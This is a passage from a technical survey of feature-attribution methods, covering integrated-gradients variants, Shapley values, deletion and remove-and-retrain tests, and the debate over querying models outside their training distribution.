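A second measure is how quickly the network's confidence returns when it receives only the highlighted regions. On ImageNet with the Inception network, integrated gradients scored 0.499, and Guided IG scored 0.516 without anchors and 0.551 with 40. On Open Images, the scores were 0.694, 0.634 and 0.734, in the same order. Guided IG with anchors scored higher than integrated gradients on both data sets. This is stronger evidence than the human annotations, although partly hidden photographs are also out-of-distribution inputs.

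### Blurring instead of dimming

Blur IG, by Xu and colleagues, starts from a completely blurred version of the photograph and gradually makes it sharper. If L(α) is the photograph after blurring with a Gaussian of variance α, the attribution of a pixel is the integral of

∂f/∂L · ∂L/∂α

as α falls from a large value to zero. The analyst doesn't have to choose a separate baseline, but does have to choose a maximum blur strong enough to remove all information.

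Xu and colleagues chose this path because blurring can remove features but not create them. Formally, they require that as the blur increases, a point brighter than its surroundings never gets brighter and a darker one never gets darker. They cite a theorem that the Gaussian is the only filter of its kind that meets this and a few other natural conditions. However, the theorem is about the structure of an image and doesn't address how probable the image is. The nearly uniform images at the start of the path are uncommon, unlike slightly blurred photographs.

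The path also shows the level of detail at which a network recognizes an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution accumulated while the width of the blur fell from 6 to 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog, most of it accumulated below 3 pixels, which makes sense because dog breeds differ in fine details.

In another example, a network correctly recognized a carton of eggnog. Blur IG highlighted the label, while integrated gradients highlighted the top of the carton. Xu and colleagues then found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour, but without the label, as water jugs. This evidence from separate images supports Blur IG's explanation, but it is only one case. In the table above, Blur IG was clearly better than integrated gradients on Open Images and about equal on the other two data sets.

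### Following a generative model

A generative model can supply more realistic points between the baseline and the photograph. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, use a variational autoencoder, whose decoder g turns a short code z into a picture. They look for the path between two codes that minimizes

∫₀¹ ‖d g(z(t))/dt‖ dt

Manifold IG follows a geodesic, which is the path through the autoencoder's space of codes that minimizes the total distance the decoded picture travels through pixel space. The path can curve to avoid sudden changes in the picture. Manifold IG then integrates the classifier's gradients along the decoded pictures. It keeps completeness because it is still a path method, but the path ends at the autoencoder's reconstruction of the photograph, not at the photograph itself.

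Zaher and colleagues tested it on photographs of pets and flowers. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the attributions predict for a random perturbation and the actual change. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions when the input changes slightly. Lower is better for both:

| Method | Pets, sensitivity | Pets, infidelity | Flowers, sensitivity | Flowers, infidelity |
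|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Blur IG | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Zaher and colleagues also altered photographs so that the attributions from integrated gradients resembled those of an unrelated picture, while the predicted class stayed the same. For the pet photographs, the similarity between the attributions before and after the attack, where 1 means identical, was 0.36 to 0.48 for integrated gradients and 0.86 to 0.91 for Manifold IG, depending on the network. They acknowledge that an attack designed for Manifold IG might work better against it, since this one targeted integrated gradients.

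These results come from a setting that favours the method. Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs, so the decoded images resemble the classifiers' training data. They also added black and white images to the autoencoder's training data so it could reproduce the usual baselines. The tests do not measure how well the method would explain an ordinary classifier with a separately trained autoencoder.

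*Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes Latent Integrated Gradients, which also replaces the black baseline. A generative network edits the photograph until the classifier's output for the class is close to zero, and the edited picture, a kind of counterfactual, serves as the baseline. The method moves in steps between the two pictures' codes, generates a picture at each step, and averages the gradients at these pictures. It then multiplies the average by the overall difference xi − x′i. The generated pictures seldom lie on a straight line in pixel space, so this formula does not generally satisfy completeness. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's change at that step before summing would restore completeness.

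### Blends of words

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Integrated gradients needs continuous values, so it blends embeddings instead of words. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, though they concede that it is not a valid input for a text network. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so an embedding of all zeros represents, in the limit, an unimportant word.

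The method found useful patterns despite this. In a network that predicts what kind of answer a question requires, it correctly linked "how many" to numbers and showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In the tests of LIME-LLM described earlier, integrated gradients agreed with human annotators much better than LIME did.

The points between zero and a word's embedding usually match no word, and the model was trained only on its vocabulary's embeddings. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) argues that gradients at such points can make attributions worse. It replaces the straight line with a path through points near real words. Each coordinate must still move from its baseline value to its final value without reversing direction. Embeddings have so many coordinates that a real word rarely meets this condition on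 all of them, so the points on the path may not be words themselves. The new path did better than integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another curved path that stays close to words. It outperformed existing methods on almost all of the three measures used for sentiment classification and question answering.

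Another problem is that the straight line changes every word at once, so halfway along it every embedding the model receives is a blend of a word and the baseline. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time along a straight path and keeps the others at their true values, so the model receives at most one unfamiliar embedding at a time. It recommends the mask token as the baseline where possible, because many language models learn during training to handle it as a replacement for missing words. But each word's attribution covers the change in output from masking that word alone, so the attributions need not add up to the difference between the outputs for the full sentence and a fully masked one.

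A mask token can also be an unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a model trained further to classify the sentiment of single words. The mask token never occurs in the new training data, so its predicted sentiment depends largely on the model's starting weights and settings. An explanation that compares a word with the mask then depends on this arbitrary value. Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on copies of the texts with most of the tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six data sets, but it requires training the model differently before explaining it.

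Hase and colleagues also compared explanation methods by how well they found words that preserve the model's confidence when kept or reduce it when removed. Given equal computation, integrated gradients did not consistently beat a random search. This result doesn't show that its attributions are random, because the test rewards finding the best set of words, and a random search can try many sets directly and keep the best one.

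### Activations inside a network

Analysts can also apply the formula to the activations of a layer inside the network, treating the remaining layers as f. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method to internal neurons. For image networks, *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (2022) describes a version that sends the network blended images as usual but integrates the gradients at a hidden layer. The network itself produces the activations used in this version, although in response to unnatural images.

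With a language model, an analyst can blend the activations directly. For example, the analyst runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of France is" and records a layer's activations for each prompt. The analyst then replaces the activations with blends that shift in steps from the first set to the second, and computes the gradient of the score for "Paris" at each step. Units with large attributions may encode the name of the country.

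The activations at both ends of this path come from real prompts, but the blends between them may not match any prompt. Suppose one unit is active only for Italy and another only for France, so that the activations are (1, 0) for the first prompt and (0, 1) for the second. Halfway along the path they are (0.5, 0.5), which perhaps no prompt produces. The later layers still return an output and a gradient, and completeness still holds for the change in output between the two ends. If the analyst uses zero activations as the baseline instead of a second prompt, that end of the path may be unrealistic too.

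### What complete and linear attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, if a method is complete and linear, you can't safely conclude from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a zero that the feature doesn't matter. People often draw both conclusions. The proof uses a weak form of linearity. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution must be the one it would get from its own function alone.

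The theorem concerns what happens when one feature varies within a distance δ of its value in the explained input. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its value, and the baseline includes values outside the interval of width 2δ.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

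Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the explained input is compatible with any attribution for the feature. Suppose a model has one feature, with an explained value of 0.5, a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.1. By completeness, the attribution is f(0.5) − f(0). Between 0.4 and 0.6, one model equals x and another equals 1 − x, so both return 0.5 at the explained value. Outside that interval, both models follow straight lines that bring them to 0.5 at the baseline. Both attributions are therefore zero, although one model is rising at the explained value and the other is falling.

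A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell the two behaviours apart. Bilodeau and colleagues express this through specificity and sensitivity, the worst-case probabilities of recognizing the first and the second behaviour correctly. For any rule based on the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves a sum of 1. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all models in the set, but a method may still succeed with a particular model or with extra knowledge about it. For a linear model, for example, attributions reveal the effect of a feature. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem instead limits the conclusions that users can draw.

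Choosing a better path does not avoid this result, because in a sum of single-feature functions every path gives feature j the attribution fj(xj) − fj(x′j). The path variants above are therefore also linear in this weak sense. Keeping the baseline and the path within the training distribution does not help either, because the attribution still depends on the model's behaviour outside the interval. For sufficiently small changes to the explained input, the plain gradient at that input does show how the output changes. In the two-model example, the gradient for B is (1, 0), which correctly shows that x2 has no effect near (0.8, 0.8), whereas integrated gradients from the baseline (1, 0) gives x2 an attribution of −0.72.

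Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because real networks might be more regular than the theorem allows for. They trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image data sets, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, were almost always close to random guessing. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

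Integrated gradients generally did worse with the data mean as its baseline than with each feature's minimum. For the first question, one likely reason is the factor xi − x′i, which is negative for any value below the mean and reverses the sign of the attribution. The same effect occurs in Model A with the baseline (1, 0), where x1 gets −0.2 even though raising x1 always raises the output. Some of the poor results may therefore come from reading an attribution as a direction of change, when it describes a contribution relative to the baseline.

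To find out how small changes to an input affect the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features can alter the output by more than 1%. The test never gives a false alarm and detects a real effect over 90% of the time, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing all the pixels of a photograph together is impractical.

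## How far each method's queries lie from the training data

All five methods can send a model inputs unlike anything in its training data, but for different reasons. The last two rows of the table give the results for models A and B. Any difference between the two models' results comes from out-of-distribution queries.

| | LIME | Counterfactual search | Permutation feature importance | Activation maximization | Integrated gradients |
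|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Outputs, and data for tables | Outputs; some versions need gradients or data | Outputs and labelled data | Gradients and the unit's activation | Gradients |
| Inputs generated | Copies with parts removed, or random rows | Trial points, then an altered copy of the input | Real rows with one value from another row | One input, adjusted step by step | Blends of the baseline and the input |
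| Typical number of queries | 1,000 for a picture, 5,000 for a table | Thousands; up to 20,000 for four answers with DiCE | One per row for each feature and shuffle | 2,560 for a picture, 76,800 for a prompt | 20 to 300 |
| What pushes them off the data | Missing parts, or features drawn separately | Small changes that ignore which values occur together | Dependence between features | The search for ever higher activation | Blends that resemble neither end |
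| When they stay on the data | Realistic fillings, or independent features | The search moves only between real rows | The feature is independent of the others | No simple condition; a good generator helps | The whole path runs through the data |
| Model A | x2 gets 0 | (0.6, 0.4) | x2 scores 0 | (1, 0.5) | x2 gets 0 |
| Model B | x2 gets 0.04 | (0.55, 0.4) | x2 scores 0.109 | (1, 0) | x2 gets −0.72 |

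The results for LIME and integrated gradients explain the input (0.8, 0.8), with (1, 0) as the baseline. The counterfactuals start from (0.4, 0.4).

The number of queries affects how much computation a method needs, but not how far its queries lie from the training data. Sarpong and Commey count one forward pass through the model for each LIME sample, and a forward and a backward pass for each step of integrated gradients. If integrated gradients starts from an implausible baseline, nearly all of its queries can be out of distribution even when it takes only twenty steps. Permutation feature importance can query a million shuffled rows that are all realistic if the features are independent.

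### Measuring the distance

There are several ways to measure how far queries lie from the training data, and all of them become less reliable as the number of features grows.

A density estimate gives each query a probability density. The kernel version places a small bump on every training row xi and averages the bumps:

p̂(q) = (1/n) · Σ K(q − xi)

where K is usually a Gaussian. A query far from all n rows gets a very low value. The number of rows needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of features. A high density also doesn't make a query typical. If 1,000 independent features each follow a standard normal distribution, almost every row lies about 32 units from the centre. The density at the centre is still about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical row, although practically no row is ever found there. An input filled with average values can therefore look more probable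 than real data.

The distance to the nearest training row is simpler to compute, but distances become more alike as features are added. Foote and Krizanc's test for forests fails on tables with many features for the same reason. For d independent standard normal features, the squared distance between two random rows has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The standard deviation is 45% of the mean with 10 features but only 1.4% with 10,000, so the nearest row is then hardly nearer than any other.

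An analyst can also train a classifier to tell queries from real data. If it does no better than chance on new examples, the queries are hard to distinguish from the data. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a small network to identify the replaced pixels in an image. It made almost no mistakes when the replacement was a fixed value. With many features, however, queries nearly always differ from real data in some small way that a classifier can detect, so high accuracy shows that a difference exists but not that it is large or that the explained model reacts to it.

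A detector can also miss kinds of altered input that were not in its own training data. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, point out that the space of out-of-distribution inputs is usually too large to cover, and that a threshold tuned on one set of them may not suit another. They use a sliding score instead of a threshold. A network compares a query's features with those typical of each class, and h is the highest similarity it finds. The score is

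s = (h(query) − h(grey picture)) / (h(original) − h(grey picture))

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Their versions of LIME and two similar methods multiply the model's output for each query by s. This reduces the influence of overconfident predictions on strange pictures, but it also treats a strange picture as evidence that the class is absent, when it may be no evidence at all.

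Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a whole set of queries with a set of real rows. It uses a similarity k(a, b), such as exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and near 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average k(query, query) + average k(row, row) − 2 · average k(query, row)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel, apart from sampling error. When all distances are nearly equal, k is nearly equal for all pairs as well, and detecting a difference takes many more samples. The result also depends on σ, and it doesn't reveal which queries are the strange ones. (The Fréchet inception distance also compares sets, but by activations inside a network.)

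### Masked time series

In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied several of these measures to the same queries. They masked the parts of a time series that an explanation ranks as unimportant and filled the gaps with zeros, the mean, or random values drawn from the data's distribution. Their own method, TimeX++, instead uses a network to generate a complete, more realistic series.

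Each cell gives the average log density from a kernel estimate, where higher is closer to the data, followed by the MMD, where lower is closer:

| Artificial data set (values per series) | Zeros | Mean | Random values | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes (50) | −36.7; 0.077 | −36.5; 0.078 | −53.9; 0.024 | −28.8; 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV (200) | −90.1; 0.167 | −83.0; 0.111 | −100.1; 0.009 | −57.9; 0.078 |
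| LowVar (400) | −432.0; 0.105 | −429.3; 0.095 | −474.5; 0.104 | −426.4; 0.073 |
| SeqComb-MV (800) | −257.0; 0.248 | −230.3; 0.074 | −260.2; 0.026 | −191.3; 0.014 |

Random values have the lowest density on all four data sets. By MMD, they are closer to the data than zeros or the mean on three of the four, and on SeqComb-UV they are also closer than TimeX++. An analyst could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used.

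The likely reason is that the measures respond to different faults. Filling with a constant keeps a series near the centre of the data, where the density is high, but makes the queries too similar, which raises the MMD. Filling with random values makes the queries more varied but produces jagged series that no real process would generate.

Zheng and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of two densities. TimeX++ had the lowest divergence on all four data sets, from 0.038 on SeqComb-MV to 0.538 on LowVar. This evidence is weakened by the fact that TimeX++ minimizes a similar divergence during training. The comparison also lacks scores for unaltered series, so it ranks the fillings but doesn't show whether any is close enough to the training data.

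### Exposure and harm

A distance measures exposure, which is how far a method's queries lie from the training data. Harm is the error that exposure causes in a user's conclusions about how the model behaves on real inputs. The measures above can't capture harm because none of them depends on the model being explained.

In the two-model example, shuffling x2 produces the same queries for both models, so both are equally exposed to inputs unlike the training data. Model A's score of zero is correct, so these inputs do no harm. Model B's score of 0.109 misleads a user who takes it to describe predictions on real rows.

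Queries can also stay close to a real input and still change the output a great deal, as adversarial examples do. Even random noise can have this effect. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random values between −0.05 and 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the copies. When they widened the range to ±0.06, it misclassified 85%. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. All these copies were numerically close to the original, so a nearest-neighbour check would not have flagged them.

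Kiourti and colleagues respond by counting two inputs as similar only if the model's raw scores for the predicted class are close too. This suits their purpose of testing whether similar inputs get similar explanations. The same rule would be a poor filter for the queries behind an explanation, because it would discard those that show where the output changes.

An analyst can estimate the harm from queries far from the data by computing the explanation again with closer queries and seeing whether it changes. Zheng and colleagues made such a comparison by removing the part of TimeX++'s objective that keeps its series close to the data. They scored the explanations by how well they found the parts of each series known to matter, where 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.891 to 0.830 on FreqShapes, from 0.759 to 0.748 on SeqComb-MV and from 0.660 to 0.642 on heart recordings, so staying near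 the data helped slightly. But a change in the explanation isn't always a correction, because conditional sampling also lowers the scores of correlated features that the model really uses.

Another option is to retrain the model several times and compare the copies' outputs on the queries. If the outputs differ, as those of Hooker and Mentch's networks did away from the diagonal, the explanation partly reflects randomness in training.

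### Deletion tests

Tests of explanations, like the explanations themselves, often query the model far from its training data. The deletion tests described in earlier sections remove the highest-ranked features and track the model's confidence. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Each test's score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels changed, so a good explanation has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. A half-deleted picture is out of distribution, much like LIME's samples, so the confidence may fall only because the model handles holes poorly.

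Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much the filling can matter. They explained a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They then ran deletion tests with four ways of removing patches. Attention masking, the last in the table, leaves the pixels alone and stops the network from using the patch in its computation. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are explanation methods that combine gradients with activations or attention inside the network. Lower values are better:

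| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White patches | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, both methods look barely better than a random order. These scores average over three classes, and a network that made the same prediction for every scan would score 0.333. The black patches were darker than anything in the test scans, and they seem to have removed most of the network's response wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the same explanations are clearly better than random.

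Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four. It avoids strange pixel values, although a scan with missing patches may still be unfamiliar to the network. The results come from one network with only 57% accuracy, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. The effect of the filling applies more generally than the ranking.

### Removing features and retraining

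The best-known attempt to solve this problem is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (The first author is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) The benchmark works like this:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
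3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better explanation.

The altered pictures are then in distribution for the new networks. On ImageNet, a network had an accuracy of 76.68% on clean images. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it. Most of the fall without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar pictures, not from lost information.

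Hooker and colleagues found that plain gradients and integrated gradients (25 steps from a black image) were no better than a random ranking of pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine explanations of several noisy copies of the image, clearly beat the random ranking.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" acknowledges that its benchmark tests a different model from the one explained, because it retrains the model after removing inputs. It also acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of some information has been removed.

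Their own demonstration shows how much the change of model matters. They generated rows with 16 features as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label is the sign of z, η and ε are noise, and only the first four entries of a are non-zero. They then removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a least-squares model fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the removal reached the four informative features.

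Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence for retraining. But all 16 features share the noise η, so a least-squares model will usually use the other 12 to subtract that noise from the informative four. The original model did rely on the features they removed, and the test without retraining correctly detected this. Retraining instead measures how much information about the label remains in the data.

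Another objection is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the test removes it, but the retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the hole. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good explanation gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

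ROAD (RemOve And Debias) makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted mean of its neighbours plus a little noise, instead of a fixed value. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. The ROAD paper tested whether explanation methods ranked in the same order when the most important pixels were removed first as when the least important were. With a fixed filling and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01. With ROAD's filling, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining therefore made little difference to the rankings, and skipping it cut the computing time to about 1% of what it was with retraining. ROAD only works for images because its filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes.

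In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) argue that both ROAR and ROAD can give an explanation a better score when it contains no more information about the model. Blurring an explanation can't add such information, because the blur uses only the explanation, but blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. The benchmarks favour connected regions, because removing them takes away whole parts of an object. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using an explanation, and retrained, accuracy was 71% if they removed scattered pixels and 28% if they removed a single rectangle. A better score on these benchmarks may therefore reflect the shape of the highlighted region more than information about the model.

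### Tests in current use

No single test has replaced ROAR, and many researchers still use deletion without retraining. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets 196 image patches to zero one at a time. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of integrated gradients, replaces pixels with a blurred copy of the picture. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes noise separately for each image to keep it as close to the data as possible. Blur and noise are probably less disruptive than black patches, but the scores still depend on which filling is used.

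Other researchers first train the model on the kind of change used in the test, such as masked text for a masking test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a faithful attribution, which must also predict the effects of changing the input.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to do this for existing classifiers. The method fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fraction β of each input. The test then removes a random selection of the parts that the explanation ranks highest, again up to β of the input. If a picture has 1,000 patches, β is 10% and the explanation marks 400 patches, the test removes at most 100 of those 400. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, they can't leak the class, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explanation method.

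The check of F-Fidelity used a good explanation method made steadily worse by adding random errors, so the correct ranking was known. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests on images, time series and text. Plain deletion sometimes scored completely random explanations above correct ones. But F-Fidelity still examines a modified copy of the model. Fine-tuning model B on rows with one feature masked would probably change its behaviour off the diagonal, and that behaviour is all that distinguishes B from A.

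A third approach examines the network's internals during the test. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built explanation maps by optimizing the insertion score. These maps had the highest insertion scores of all the methods they compared, but were fragmented and noisy. For one type of network, the optimization could make an all-black picture produce the target class.

They then identified the channels that supported the prediction on the original image, switching them off one by one until the class probability had halved. With those channels off, they repeated the insertion test. The optimized explanations kept about 80% of their score, so the partly restored images had been classified correctly mostly through other channels. This is direct evidence that a high insertion score can come from computation that the network doesn't use on the original image. The check requires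 access to the network's activations.

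## Whether explanations should stay within the training distribution

Researchers disagree about how to fill a removed feature partly because they disagree about what an explanation should describe. Chen and colleagues named the two positions. An explanation that is "true to the model" describes the function f and may use any query that helps. An explanation that is "true to the data" reflects the correlations among the features, so its queries must preserve those correlations. The names are a little misleading about the second position, because a query at a realistic input also tests the model.

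### The case for querying the model anywhere

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling with an argument about causes:

1. The values that someone enters into a program cause its output, whatever causes what in the world outside.
2. An input matters to the extent that setting it to a different value changes the output.
3. Setting some inputs does not affect the others, which keep their usual joint distribution.
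4. The analyst should therefore average over the other inputs without conditioning on the ones already set.

In symbols, if T is the set of inputs that the analyst fixes at the values xT, then

E[Y | do(XT = xT)] = E[f(xT, Xrest)]

where Y is the model's output and "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable instead of merely observing it. Suppose a model uses only a person's age. Under conditional sampling, learning that someone is retired raises the expected age and therefore changes the expected output, although the model ignores employment status. Under marginal sampling, it changes nothing.

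The theory behind the software package SHAP called for conditional sampling, but the software used marginal sampling as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal sampling is the correct method and that efforts to replace it with something closer to conditional sampling were a mistake.

Marginal sampling also has a guarantee that conditional sampling lacks. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that, when an analyst shuffles a feature freely, the average squared change in the prediction is zero only if the model does not depend on that feature. Under conditional sampling, x1 scored zero in model A even though the model depends on it.

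The first three steps of the causal argument are hard to dispute. The fourth is weaker because it doesn't show why an average should include unrealistic inputs such as retired children. The argument establishes what marginal sampling measures, but whether that measurement is useful depends on the question.

### The case for staying where the model is qualified

Freiesleben and König start from how models learn:

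1. Training data constrain a model's outputs only near the data.
2. Elsewhere, models that fit the data equally well give different outputs.
3. For most purposes, people want to know how a model behaves where it is, "at least putatively", qualified to answer.
4. An explanation that relies on outputs from elsewhere is therefore hard to interpret.

They compare such queries to asking a five-year-old who has never been to school about algebraic topology, since the child may well answer but the answer won't help.

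Hase and colleagues give a more precise reason for the last step. They argue that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, outputs also depend on arbitrary details of training, as with the mask token discussed earlier. They call this mismatch between what people expect and what the explanation conveys social misalignment. They reject the more common complaint that nobody can tell whether a model's confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. For a single trained model, they say, there is no ambiguity, because changing the features changed the output.

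The third step is a claim about what people want, and Freiesleben and König give no survey or experiment to support it. They also concede that probing a model outside its data gives insight for debugging and checking robustness. Chen and colleagues likewise say the choice depends on the purpose, but they think being true to the model is best for most applications. The two sides therefore disagree more about which purposes are common than about principle.

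### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The choice of sampling affects Shapley values most clearly. Shapley values divide an amount among the members of a team. The members join one at a time, and each member's share is what it adds on joining, averaged over all possible orders. When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the members are the features, and the amount is the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Features that have not yet joined take sampled values.

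Janzing and colleagues work through a case with two binary features. The same calculation for model A and the explained input (0.8, 0.8) starts from the expected output at each stage:

| Features that have joined | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under conditional sampling, x2 adds 0.3 if it joins first, because knowing x2 reveals x1, and adds nothing if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.15, and x1 gets the same. Under marginal sampling, x2 adds nothing in either order, and x1 gets the full 0.3.

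Marginal Shapley values don't reveal model B's extra term, which is zero on every real row, even though computing them requires out-of-distribution queries on which A and B give different outputs. The term raises the expected outputs in the two middle rows to 1.05 and 0.75. But x2 now adds 0.25 if it joins first and subtracts 0.25 if it joins second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is still zero, and x1 still gets 0.3. The same cancellation happens for every real row.

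An ignored feature can get credit even without being a perfect copy of one that the model uses. Suppose the model returns x1, the target is x1, and both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley value of x2 is then ρ·x2/2. For an explained input of (1, 1), the results are:

| Correlation | Conditional Shapley value of x2 (ignored) | Conditional permutation score of x2 (ignored) | Conditional permutation score of x1 (used) |
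|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional permutation never credits x2, which the model ignores, because it changes x2 and leaves x1 alone, so the output can't change. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that this holds for every method that changes one feature at a time, however it draws the new value. Conditional Shapley values do credit x2, because at some stages both features are missing, and learning x2 then changes which values of x1 are likely. If the user wants to know what the model uses, conditional Shapley values therefore give x2 too much credit, while conditional permutation gives x1 too little.

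The same contrast appears in scores for whole data sets. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) divides up how well the features together predict the target or, in a related version, the model's output. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses the model-output version with conditional sampling. A feature then scores zero only if learning it never changes the expected output, whichever features are already known. In the example above, x2 scores ρ²/2, which is 0.405 out of a total of 1 when the correlation is 0.9. With marginal sampling, a feature the model ignores always scores zero, as *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) introduced conditioning on a chosen set of features and lists this zero as one of that method's advantages over SAGE.

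Chen and colleagues found the effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). Conditional Shapley values still gave BMI credit and lowered the credit of the other features, whereas marginal Shapley values gave it none. An analyst can therefore change a conditional explanation by adding a column that the model never receives.

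### Debugging and robustness

A developer debugging model B needs to know that it returns 1.6 for (0.9, 0.1), and can learn this only from an out-of-distribution query. But debugging often starts with a wrong prediction on a real input. In that case, an explanation that attributes the mistake to x2 would lead the developer to inspect a part of the function that played no role in it.

If a bank removes a protected attribute such as ethnicity from its data, its model may still use features that stand in for it. Chen and colleagues suggest checking for this by including the removed attribute in a conditional explanation and seeing whether it gets credit. They acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

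Robustness checks need unusual inputs, but those inputs should resemble failures that might occur. If the sensor that measures x2 sometimes fails and reports zero, the developer should set x2 to zero. Marginal sampling instead tests what happens when one row's reading ends up in another, which is realistic for a badly merged table but not for a broken sensor. A model may also respond differently to artificial queries than to real ones, which limits what an auditor can establish with any of the five methods.

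### Learning about the world from a model

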